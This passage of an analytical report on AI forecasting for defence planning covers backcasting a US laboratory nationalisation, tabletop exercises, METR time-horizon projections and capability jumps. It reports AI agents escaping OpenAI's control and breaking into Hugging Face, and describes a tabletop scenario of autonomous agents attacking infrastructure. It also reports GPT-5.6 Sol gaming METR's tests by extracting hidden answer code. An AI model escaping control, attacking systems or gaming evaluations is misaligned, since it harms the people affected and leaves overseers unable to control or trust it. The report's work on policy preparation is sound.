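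Only some runs include a backcast. Without one, the exercise is a useful test of how officials respond to a crisis, but it is not backcasting. The backcast, called "The Day Before", was a standard part of the nuclear format, but the AGI series has made it optional, even though it is the step that matters most for prevention. Two hours may be too short for it.

The organisers also tell players to assume that technology and world politics have barely changed, except where the scenario specifies otherwise. This lets officials reason about offices and weaknesses they know, and the assumption may be close to true over 12 months. It fits a 2030 end state badly, because the path to nationalisation might involve a new Congress, a new president or a collapse in private funding, and the assumption excludes these unless the organisers write them in.

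#### What the Robot Insurgency players asked for

Robot Insurgency ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, investigators confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate.

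In every run, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Doing both at once would be very hard, so players asked for a way to trace AI attacks quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

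Their other requests included:

- a way to shut down selected robots and infrastructure, worked out with the companies that make and run them
- backup systems for essentials such as finance, food and health care
- communications that a rogue AI could not compromise
- a private channel to China for this kind of emergency
- a response plan written before the crisis.

Players disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In two runs that included backcasting, players worked on how to build shutdown switches into many kinds of products, and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

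These requests could be turned into gates, but they lack costs, owners and start dates. The players were also a narrower group than their roles suggest, since 33 of the 50 people in the four runs were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials. The exercises did not test whether any of the requests would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with some of the requested items in place, such as the ability to trace the attack. The results would be a better guide to what to buy.

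### A full chain: a laboratory nationalised by 2030

Under the earlier definition, a federal official must have held legal power over a leading laboratory for 90 consecutive days by 1 January 2030, and used it on the record at least once. Counting back 90 days puts the latest start date at 3 October 2029.

Suppose the study is for the Defense Department, which worries that it may have to run a laboratory before it is ready. What counts as a gate depends on the client. The Department does not control acts of Congress, so they are flags in this study, but they would be gates in a study for a congressional committee.

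In one route, an emergency leads the president to sign an order just before 3 October 2029 placing a laboratory under a federal official. If the White House needs three weeks to choose a law to rely on, draft the order and find the official, investigators must have identified the laboratory's model as the cause of a disaster by 12 September. If they needed a week, about as long as OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack after it ended, the disaster happened by 5 September. In this version, AI agents black out a large city and the company can't stop them. Before that, the company's controls were too weak, and the government had no milder power that it trusted. Much of this is already true. OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July 2026, and the White House accord is voluntary.

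The other route involves no disaster. It starts with a request like the one in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, described by Predd and colleagues, in which a leading US company says it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support. Players in that exercise discussed investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data, all of which could leave the company in charge. Support becomes control if the contract lets an official overrule the managers on what the company trains and who may use it. Suppose that clause must take effect by 3 October 2029, the laboratory needs two months to move its training to a government site, and the site takes 18 months to build. The site must then open by 3 August 2029, and Congress must have provided the money by 3 February 2028. Before that, the company must have wanted the deal, perhaps because investors would not fund its next model.

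| Latest date | Emergency route | Contract route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | An official has held the power for 90 days and used it | An official has held the power for 90 days and used it |
| 3 October 2029 | The president's order takes effect | The contract clause takes effect |
| 12 September 2029 | Investigators trace the blackout to the laboratory's model | The laboratory is moving its training to the government site |
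| 5 September 2029 | AI agents black out a large city | The move continues |
| 3 August 2029 | No step required | The government site opens |
| 3 February 2028 | No step required | Congress has paid for the site |
| Late 2027 | No step required | Investors refuse to fund the laboratory's next model |
| December 2026 | Safeguards are voluntary | The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure |

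The routes have only the end state in common. A team that can't think of a second route could use dice, as threatcasting does. It would make numbered lists of triggers, legal powers and people who might want a takeover, roll to pick one item from each list, and try to connect the three into a route.

#### Necessary and plausible steps

To test whether a step is necessary, the analyst tries to write a believable route without it. The contract route reaches the end state without the blackout or the president's order, so these steps are only plausible. But if the courts suspend the official's power within 90 days, both routes fail. President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, on 2 June. A takeover that ended the same way would not meet the definition.

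Three conditions pass the test: a legal power takes effect by 3 October 2029, it remains in force for 90 days, and the official uses it on the record. These conditions follow from the definition, but they still limit how high the estimate can be. If a team thinks there is a 10% chance that such a power will take effect in time and survive in court, it cannot consistently put the chance of the end state above 10%.

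A takeover would not require a staffed office, although the first, quick version of this backcast treated one as necessary. An official with two assistants could meet the definition of a takeover by issuing a single order and leaving the managers to run everything else. An office is likely, but its absence in 2028 would not rule out a takeover.

#### Gates and flags for the two routes

| Gate or flag | Route | Owner of the gate, or source for the flag | Date |
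|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: propose a law that ends any takeover after 60 days unless Congress extends it | Both | The Department's general counsel | Draft from September 2027; send to Congress by March 2028 |
| Gate: agree with laboratories on how to isolate a dangerous model for 30 days while managers stay in charge | Emergency | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Start in January 2027; rehearse by September 2027 |
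| Gate: write standard computing contracts that give no official a veto over all of a company's training | Contract | The Department's head of acquisition | Start in March 2027; finish by December 2027 |
| Flag: a federal agency blames a US laboratory's model for cutting off an essential service to 100,000 people | Emergency | The agency's public notice | Any day until 12 September 2029 |
| Flag: Congress provides at least $10 billion for AI computing that the government will own | Contract | The spending act | By 3 February 2028 |
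| Flag: Congress passes a law that limits takeovers to 60 days, which would signal movement away from the end state | Both | The published act | By 3 October 2029 |

The proposed 60-day limit affects a necessary condition for the end state, so it could block both routes if the law covers contracts as well as emergency orders. However, the limit could prevent the end state as defined without preventing the harm. A 59-day takeover would not meet the definition, but it could still drive away a laboratory's best researchers. The analysts should ask the Department which outcome it fears before they recommend the limit.

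The team also learns something when a flag does not appear. If Congress has not provided the money by 3 February 2028, the contract route as written is closed. A government could still skip the 18 months of building by renting an existing data centre, but the team would then need to redraw the route. The team can do all this before assigning probabilities to the flags.

### How a backward chain fails

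If the analysts had stopped after the emergency route, they would have told the Department to prevent and contain attacks. The Department could do all of that well and still end up in charge of a laboratory through a computing contract. A second route does not help if it only replaces the blackout with the theft of a model by foreign spies, because every later step is the same. Comparing the two routes step by step shows how much the new one adds.

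A flag needs a number or a named event, and a public source where someone will look for it. "The government and the laboratories grow closer" could describe almost any month of 2026, so a watch officer would learn nothing from it. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) saw the effect of missing thresholds when senior German, Dutch and French officials played a Day After exercise. The officials had no agreed point at which an AI incident became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

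Some gates fail because nobody owns them. The selective shutdown that the Robot Insurgency players wanted would involve robot makers, some of them abroad, the companies that use the robots, and at least one federal agency. Each could reasonably wait for the others to act. Writing "government" in the owner column, as some of the 2017 groups did, doesn't solve this. A better entry names one office and what it will give up to do the work. If no office would accept those terms, the gate still has no owner.

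Assigning dates to the steps shows which ones cannot fit. If Congress waited until October 2028 to fund the government site, the building would be ready in April 2030 and the laboratory would finish moving in June, eight months too late. Gates can also run out of time. The 2017 group with the cash register planned to spend four years developing rules to keep people involved in medical decisions and the next four putting them into effect. On that timetable, a team that started in December 2026 would still be drafting the rules when the 2030 deadline passed.

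A chain of events that fits its dates can still mislead defenders, because each date is the latest possible one. The emergency route works only if the blackout happens by 5 September 2029, but the blackout could happen in 2027. The plan to isolate a dangerous model therefore starts in January 2027, although a planner who looked only at the deadline could put it off until the end of 2028.

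## Projecting forward from current trends

A backward chain gives the latest date on which each step could happen. Forward extrapolation estimates when a step will happen if present trends continue. An analyst working forward has five tasks:

1. Choose a measure that has a number, a history and some connection to the question.
2. Choose the data window, meaning the years whose measurements will set the trend.
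3. Fit a growth curve to those measurements.
4. Extend the curve to a threshold, and give the resulting date an error range.
5. Argue from the capability at that date to a military or political consequence.

The first four are mostly arithmetic, although the choices behind the arithmetic can change the answer by more than a year. The last needs a different kind of evidence.

### Choosing a measure

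A trend is hard to project when its measure has a maximum. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. It could double once more, to 92%, but not again after that. The length of task that agents can handle has no maximum, so it is easier to project.

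The best-known measure from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

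METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that turns these attempts into a horizon. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates, which can be far shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A planner who needs work done correctly four times out of five should project the 80% horizon.

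### From 320 minutes to a working month

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its value on any date t is:

h(t) = h0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

The starting horizon is h0, the starting date is t0 and the doubling time is d. To find when the horizon will reach a threshold H, the analyst rearranges the formula:

t = t0 + d × log2(H/h0)

Two models illustrate how d is calculated. The table published with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026 lists a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. That is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days. A trend based on two points is fragile, and at the extremes of the two models' error ranges the same calculation gives anything from 60 to about 400 days. METR therefore fits a line through many models, plotting horizons on a logarithmic scale so that steady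 doubling appears straight.

If the threshold is a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours (10,020 minutes), the horizon has to grow 31.3-fold from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or 4.97 doublings. METR's table gives three doubling times, each for a different window.

| Data window | Doubling time | Time needed for 4.97 doublings | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |
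| Models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
| Models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |

The choice of window alone moves the date by about 17 months. The window from 2019 covers the most generations of models, but METR had to take its earliest values from an older set of tasks. The window from 2024 reflects the recent pace, but that may be a temporary spurt, and METR's table gives no error range for this window's estimate. An analyst with no strong reason to prefer one window should report all three dates, because choosing a window after seeing the dates makes it too easy to get the answer the sponsor expected.

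The projected date also depends on which tasks are used. METR's previous set had 170 tasks, and the January version has 228. On the old set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days. If that trend continued, models would reach a time horizon of one working month in March 2028. The new set moves that date six months earlier, although both trends are based on mostly the same models.

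The starting point also affects the projected date. If an analyst had started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used the 2019 window, the projected date would have been February 2029, about seven months later than the one in the table. METR (2026), a note by a main author of the original paper, gives 2030 as the date that the long-run trend implied. Recent models are above that trend, so a projection that starts from one of them gives an earlier date even when it uses the old, slower doubling time.

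#### The error range

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 170 to 729 minutes. With the central doubling time of 130.8 days, the low end gives a projected date of January 2028 and the high end gives April 2027. Holding the starting horizon at 320 minutes and varying the doubling time across its own interval, 107 to 161 days, gives May 2027 to February 2028. The two errors are correlated, because a high estimate for the newest model also makes the fitted line steeper. If both shift the date in the same direction, the range widens to January 2027 to June 2028.

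Even that range assumes steady doubling. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a curve that levels off because the data show no slowing yet, and small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. Growth could also speed up. A system that could finish any task a person can would have an unlimited horizon, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such a system existed.

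A small change in the shape of the curve matters much more later than at first. Suppose the next doubling takes 130.8 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month in May 2027 instead of September, and becomes infinite in June 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches a working month in January 2028 and never becomes infinite. METR notes that in one well-known forecasting model, uncertainty about this shape can put the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Feedback from AI doing AI research could cause such a speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR has estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

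### Where the measurements run out

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. An extra term in its calculation had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, which hardly affects a projection. Cutting Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by the full 20% would delay the projected date for a horizon of one working month by about six weeks at the middle doubling time. An error in the starting value shifts the date only once, so it matters less than an error in the doubling time, which accumulates with every doubling.

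The test's upper limit is a bigger problem. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used in January. None of those tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Going from 320 minutes to 16 hours takes about 1.6 doublings, and reaching a working month takes another 3.4. More than two-thirds of the doublings in the worked projection therefore lie beyond the range these tasks can reliably test.

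Even below the ceiling, the data are sparse. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models stood in 2025, and points out that their topics were public. A laboratory could have improved its models' scores by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. When METR removed the public tasks from its later set, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, though most other models' horizons barely changed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a few optimisation problems happened to suit the model, which would mean that a handful of tasks can move the leading model's horizon by about 40%.

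Claude Opus 4.6's published interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. An analyst who switched to a shorter doubling time because of that one model would have had very little evidence for the change.

By June 2026, the result for a new model depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

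| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at the middle doubling time. The working month was about 17 months away on the lowest reading, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed it on the highest.

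#### The update of November 2026

METR has since extended its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

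Those figures allow a new projection from 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. If a week is 40 hours, a working month is another 2.1 doublings away, which at 3.6 months each gives about April 2027. That falls between the two earlier dates in the projection table. The trend from the longest window now looks too slow for this kind of task. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, calculated that the long-run trend would produce a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and a working week is already twice that. But the April date depends on press accounts that give no error range, and on tasks that differ from those behind the January table, so this evidence is too weak to justify dropping the later dates.

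### From test tasks to real work

The November tests also included work that a computer cannot score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a checkable answer, and a defence analyst has to ask how much military work consists of such tasks.

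Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks differed from real ones. METR's tasks involved no other agents to work with or compete against, few limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure is almost useless for judging whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. That goes too far, since METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different levels. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Still, military operations ordinarily involve opponents, scarce resources and serious consequences for mistakes, so the objection matters more to a defence ministry than to a software company.

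Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from inside the laboratories to compare 80% horizons on real work with those that benchmark scores imply. On real work, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while a specialist who already knows the work might finish up to ten times faster. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate even while the agents improve.

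If real work always lagged the benchmark by a factor of 33, it would reach the same level five doublings later. At the middle doubling time, that is a delay of about 22 months, from September 2027 to the summer of 2029. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case no fixed delay would correct the date. Seven or eight months of workplace data are too few to establish a long-run rate, but they justify publishing two dates, one for benchmark tasks and one for the work the client cares about.

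### Writing a scenario forward

A curve projects a level of capability but not how governments and companies will respond to it. To predict those responses, some analysts write a story one period at a time, asking at each stage what would most plausibly happen next. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following one, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* says that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

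AI 2027 combines estimates with invention in its account of China in mid-2026. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its leading company is six months behind the best American one. China's leader then decides to nationalise the country's AI research. Within a year the best researchers have merged into one collective, which soon has almost half of China's AI computing power. Other researchers can check the 12% against data on chips, but the decision to nationalise is a judgement about how China's leader would respond. With the same 12% and the same six-month gap, the leader could have left the companies alone, spent more on smuggled chips or proposed a treaty. If a reader can change a decision in the scenario without having to change any of the earlier numbers, that decision did not come from the trends.

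AI 2027 relies largely on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, but only for 2025 and 2026. From 2027 on, AI systems in the scenario speed up AI research, and the projections are raised accordingly. The scenario treats it as plausible that the progress assigned to 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. At publication, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Someone who took the title as their middle estimate would plan for too early a date.

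*AI 2027* has two endings. The first, a race that goes badly, is closer to pure forward extrapolation, though by the second draft the writers had already seen where one version of the story went. After finishing it, they added a second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and this took several attempts. They chose the kind of ending before they worked out the events leading to it, so this branch is partly a backcast, even though it reads forward from the present. That doesn't make it implausible, but its existence is weak evidence that present trends lead anywhere hopeful.

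Outsiders have only the writers' word that a scenario's ending wasn't chosen in advance. A defence team can offer better evidence by finalising each period before it starts the next, and by recording which alternatives it rejected and why. If the rejected alternatives are nearly always the calmer ones, the team was probably steering the scenario toward a crisis from the start.

### From capability to strategic consequence

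Suppose a team accepts September 2027 as the date when AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, and wants to conclude that the country whose company reaches that point first could force a rival to back down in a crisis. That conclusion depends on several further claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Chance if the earlier claims hold |
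|---|---|---|
| By September 2027, a model completes month-long software tasks half the time | Tests with tasks of that length | 60% |
| The model can do comparable cyberattacks against defenders who react | Trials on realistic networks with live defenders | 50% |
| The armed forces have it in use within a year | Contracts, security approvals and trained units | 50% |
| The rival neither matches it nor repairs its networks in time | The gap between developers, and records of how fast operators fix faults | 40% |
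| The government threatens to use it, and the rival backs down | Past crises and knowledge of the rival's leaders | 30% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of 1.8%. If better tests made the capability claim certain, the result would rise only to 3%. The team would learn more in the next month by studying live defenders or the rival's leaders than by refining the trend line. The 1.8% covers only one route to the advantage, and there may be others, so the chance that the leading country gains any advantage may be higher.

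The claim about putting the model into use is easy to skip because a company can release a model in a day. Even in *AI 2027*, where AI advances very fast, the Defense Department's procurement rules slow the use of the leading company's systems in late 2026. A study that assumes the military can do something as soon as a model can leaves out this delay.

Capability trends are even less useful for forecasting political decisions, such as whether a government will nationalise a laboratory. The formula for h(t) gives only a number of hours for any date. To forecast a government takeover from that number, an analyst has to add a rule, for instance that governments seize laboratories once AI agents have carried out a serious attack. The events of 2026 do not support that rule. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September the White House responded to a year of such incidents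 with a voluntary accord. But one case can't establish that governments never seize laboratories after a serious attack, because a more damaging attack might have produced a different response.

Forward analysts can attach several possible responses to the same capability date. If the projection reaches a working month in September 2027, they might describe a renewed voluntary accord, compulsory audits and federal control of training, then ask specialists in law and congressional politics how likely each would be. The spread of dates matters here only if it changes who makes the decision. All three dates in the projection table fall before the next president takes office in January 2029, so the present administration would probably be the one to respond. On METR's original date of 2030, its successor would decide, and analysts would need new estimates.

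## Which method can represent a sudden jump in AI progress

Whether AI progress jumped in 2026 depends on the measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, put the best AI score at 0.50% in March 2026, after rescoring, and 30.16% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls the model "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

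The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, stayed close to its trend over the same period. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that pace the index would have risen by 15 points instead of 17, so Astra was about seven weeks ahead of the trend.

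Both results can be true because a single test is informative only over a narrow range of ability. Weak models score near zero even while they improve, and strong ones all score near 100%. In between, a small gain in ability turns many failures into successes. Suppose the odds of success on some test (successes divided by failures) double with every point on the index, and the index rises by 16 points a year, or four points every three months. A model that scores 0.5% would be followed three months later by one that scores 7%, and three months after that by one that scores 56%, even though the index rose at a constant rate.

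The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this pattern. Progress sped up in percentage points, from about 30 in four months to 33 in six weeks. But if the scores are read as success rates, the odds of success doubled roughly every three weeks in both periods, which is steady growth. Three scores are too few to show which scale is right, and they also reflect how few moves a model needs. They can't establish a discontinuity either, because the test was new in March and there was no earlier trend to compare them with.

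Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes each puzzle to the model and stores its notes between moves. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. On a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely shared comparison, which TNW itself had repeated, mixed the two harnesses by setting Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

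Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, the Anthropic model that scored 30.16% in July. If the vendor's claim is right, the best score with any harness hardly changed between the July model and the September one. Attackers would use whichever harness worked best, so a defence analyst should record the best score as well as the like-for-like one.

The right measure depends on which threat concerns the planner. The Epoch index suits questions about broad strength, such as how far one country's AI is ahead of another's. Planners concerned about a single skill, such as breaking into a defended network, need a test of that skill, because the index is an average and may barely move when a system acquires it. ARC-AGI-3 is a poor substitute for such a test, since its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, but it does show how quickly a narrow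 skill can go from almost absent to common while the general trend looks steady.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. For each trend, the researchers estimated the past rate of progress, projected it forward from the last record and expressed any progress beyond that projection as years at the past rate. In their example, a measure stands at 600 and rises by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. They also judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for the break to stand out.

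Fifteen of the 38 trends had a large jump, and in 12 of the 38 (32%) the jump stood out clearly. The researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so they treat these shares as a loose upper bound. The choice of measure mattered here too. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

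These figures do not give a usable probability for AI, because they yield two very different estimates and there is no strong reason to prefer either. On average, each trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, which implies a 0.3% chance over three years. But 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind, which implies a chance of about 35% over the same period if an AI measure gets ten new data points a year. The estimates differ because old trends often went decades between data points, whereas AI developers release new models every few weeks.

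Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. But ten years is a very high threshold for AI. At METR's middle doubling time of about 131 days, a ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon by roughly 250 million. A more useful threshold for defence is the time defenders need to respond. If a ministry takes 18 months to replace vulnerable software, an 18-month jump could leave it exposed, even though AI Impacts would not have counted that jump.

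The rate of progress after a jump is also uncertain. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump should lead analysts to expect further fast progress. One counterexample is the steamship Great Eastern, which was far larger than any earlier ship. Shipbuilders apparently took about forty years to build a larger one. After a jump, analysts should therefore project faster growth, no growth and growth at the old rate, all starting from the new level.

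### The case for backcasting

A backcast can start from a jump that no trend predicts. Suppose the end state is that on 1 March 2029 a rival's AI can disable most of a country's military supply networks within a day, when a month earlier it needed weeks. Analysts can ask what the armed forces must have had in place by the end of February, such as paper supply records, practice in working without the network and an officer with authority to disconnect it. They do not have to explain the jump first, because these precautions would help whatever its cause.

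Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, support this kind of planning with recent history. American policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes those forces could produce. Chorev and Predd conclude that security leaders should prepare for AI-driven crises however much they expect from AI. The argument works well for cheap precautions but is weaker for expensive ones, because planners could justify any budget by imagining a large enough jump.

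Analysts can't learn a jump's date, probability or cause by assuming that it happens. They picked 1 March 2029, but 2028 or 2035 would have been an equally valid starting point. The advance might come from a better training method, a much larger training run, the theft of a foreign model or two changed settings in a harness. Satellite images might show the data centre for a larger training run years ahead, but outsiders would probably see no sign of the changed settings. Each cause needs different flags and gates. If the chain contains only the entry "capability jumps", it has a gap where the defenders most need a warning.

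Analysts often leave out sudden jumps even when their method allows them. van Notten (2005), in *Writing on the Wall*, a doctoral thesis on scenario development, reports that scenarios do not address discontinuity "as a matter of course", although doing so is one of the reasons for using them. *Excluded futures* (2020) finds a "continuity bias" in global assessments of climate, energy and biodiversity, which favour futures that unfold gradually from present trends. It attributes this partly to decision-makers' preference for conventional futures and partly to the appeal of futures that are easy to model. Neither work is about defence backcasts, and a team that starts from a feared future may be less prone to the problem. But if the team chooses an end state that current trends would reach anyway, its backcast will not contain a jump.

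### The case for working forward

Some apparent jumps are steady exponential growth that people had projected in a straight line. Suppose a measure starts at 100 and doubles every six months. After one year it reaches 400, a gain of 300. Someone who expects it to gain another 300 every year will predict 1,000 at the end of the third year, but it will reach 6,400. That person will be shocked even though the trend never changed. An analyst who fits an exponential curve will predict 6,400.

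The same choice of curve can make a historical jump look smaller. AI Impacts calculated that the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes grew linearly or exponentially. The size of British warships, however, had been following a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it becomes infinite at a particular date. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. But a curve that accounts for a past jump can still give absurd forecasts. This one implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, which analysts should note before adopting a hyperbola for AI.

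Forward extrapolation can sometimes predict a jump in one measure from steady growth in another. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. Grace argues that someone watching rockets could have foreseen this. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, but they did not count in the transatlantic record until they could cross the ocean. Any ballistic missile with that range has to be extremely fast, so the gradual rise in range led to a sudden drop in delivery time.

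AI may have thresholds like this. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI system halves its error rate on each step every six months.

| Time | Error rate per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 1% |
| After 6 months | 10% | 12% |
| After 12 months | 5% | 36% |
| After 18 months | 2.5% | 60% |

A ministry that counts only completed attacks will see almost nothing and then, within a year, a serious threat. If it also measures the error rate per step, it can anticipate the threat. Real attacks may tolerate more errors than this implies, because an attacker can often retry a failed step.

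Forward models can also include a jump that no present trend implies. An analyst might assume a 5% chance each year of a jump worth two years of progress. A capability that is five years away on the trend then has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of arriving within three. The 14% follows from the 5%, but the analyst had to assume the 5%, so in this respect the forward model has no advantage over a backcast that assumes the jump.

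### When AI speeds up AI research

The best-developed forward models of a break concern AI systems that help to build their successors. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Their condition for this loop to sustain itself, with simpler symbols, is:

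r × u × c > 1

- r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency rises when developers need less computing to train a model to a given level.
- u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index.
- c is the number of index points that developers gain when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

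If the product is above one, progress keeps speeding up even when a company adds no people or chips. If it is below one, growth fades unless those inputs keep growing.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself only if u exceeds 1/6.5, meaning each index point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. To estimate u, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, so c times u is 0.56, and the loop needs more than 1. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

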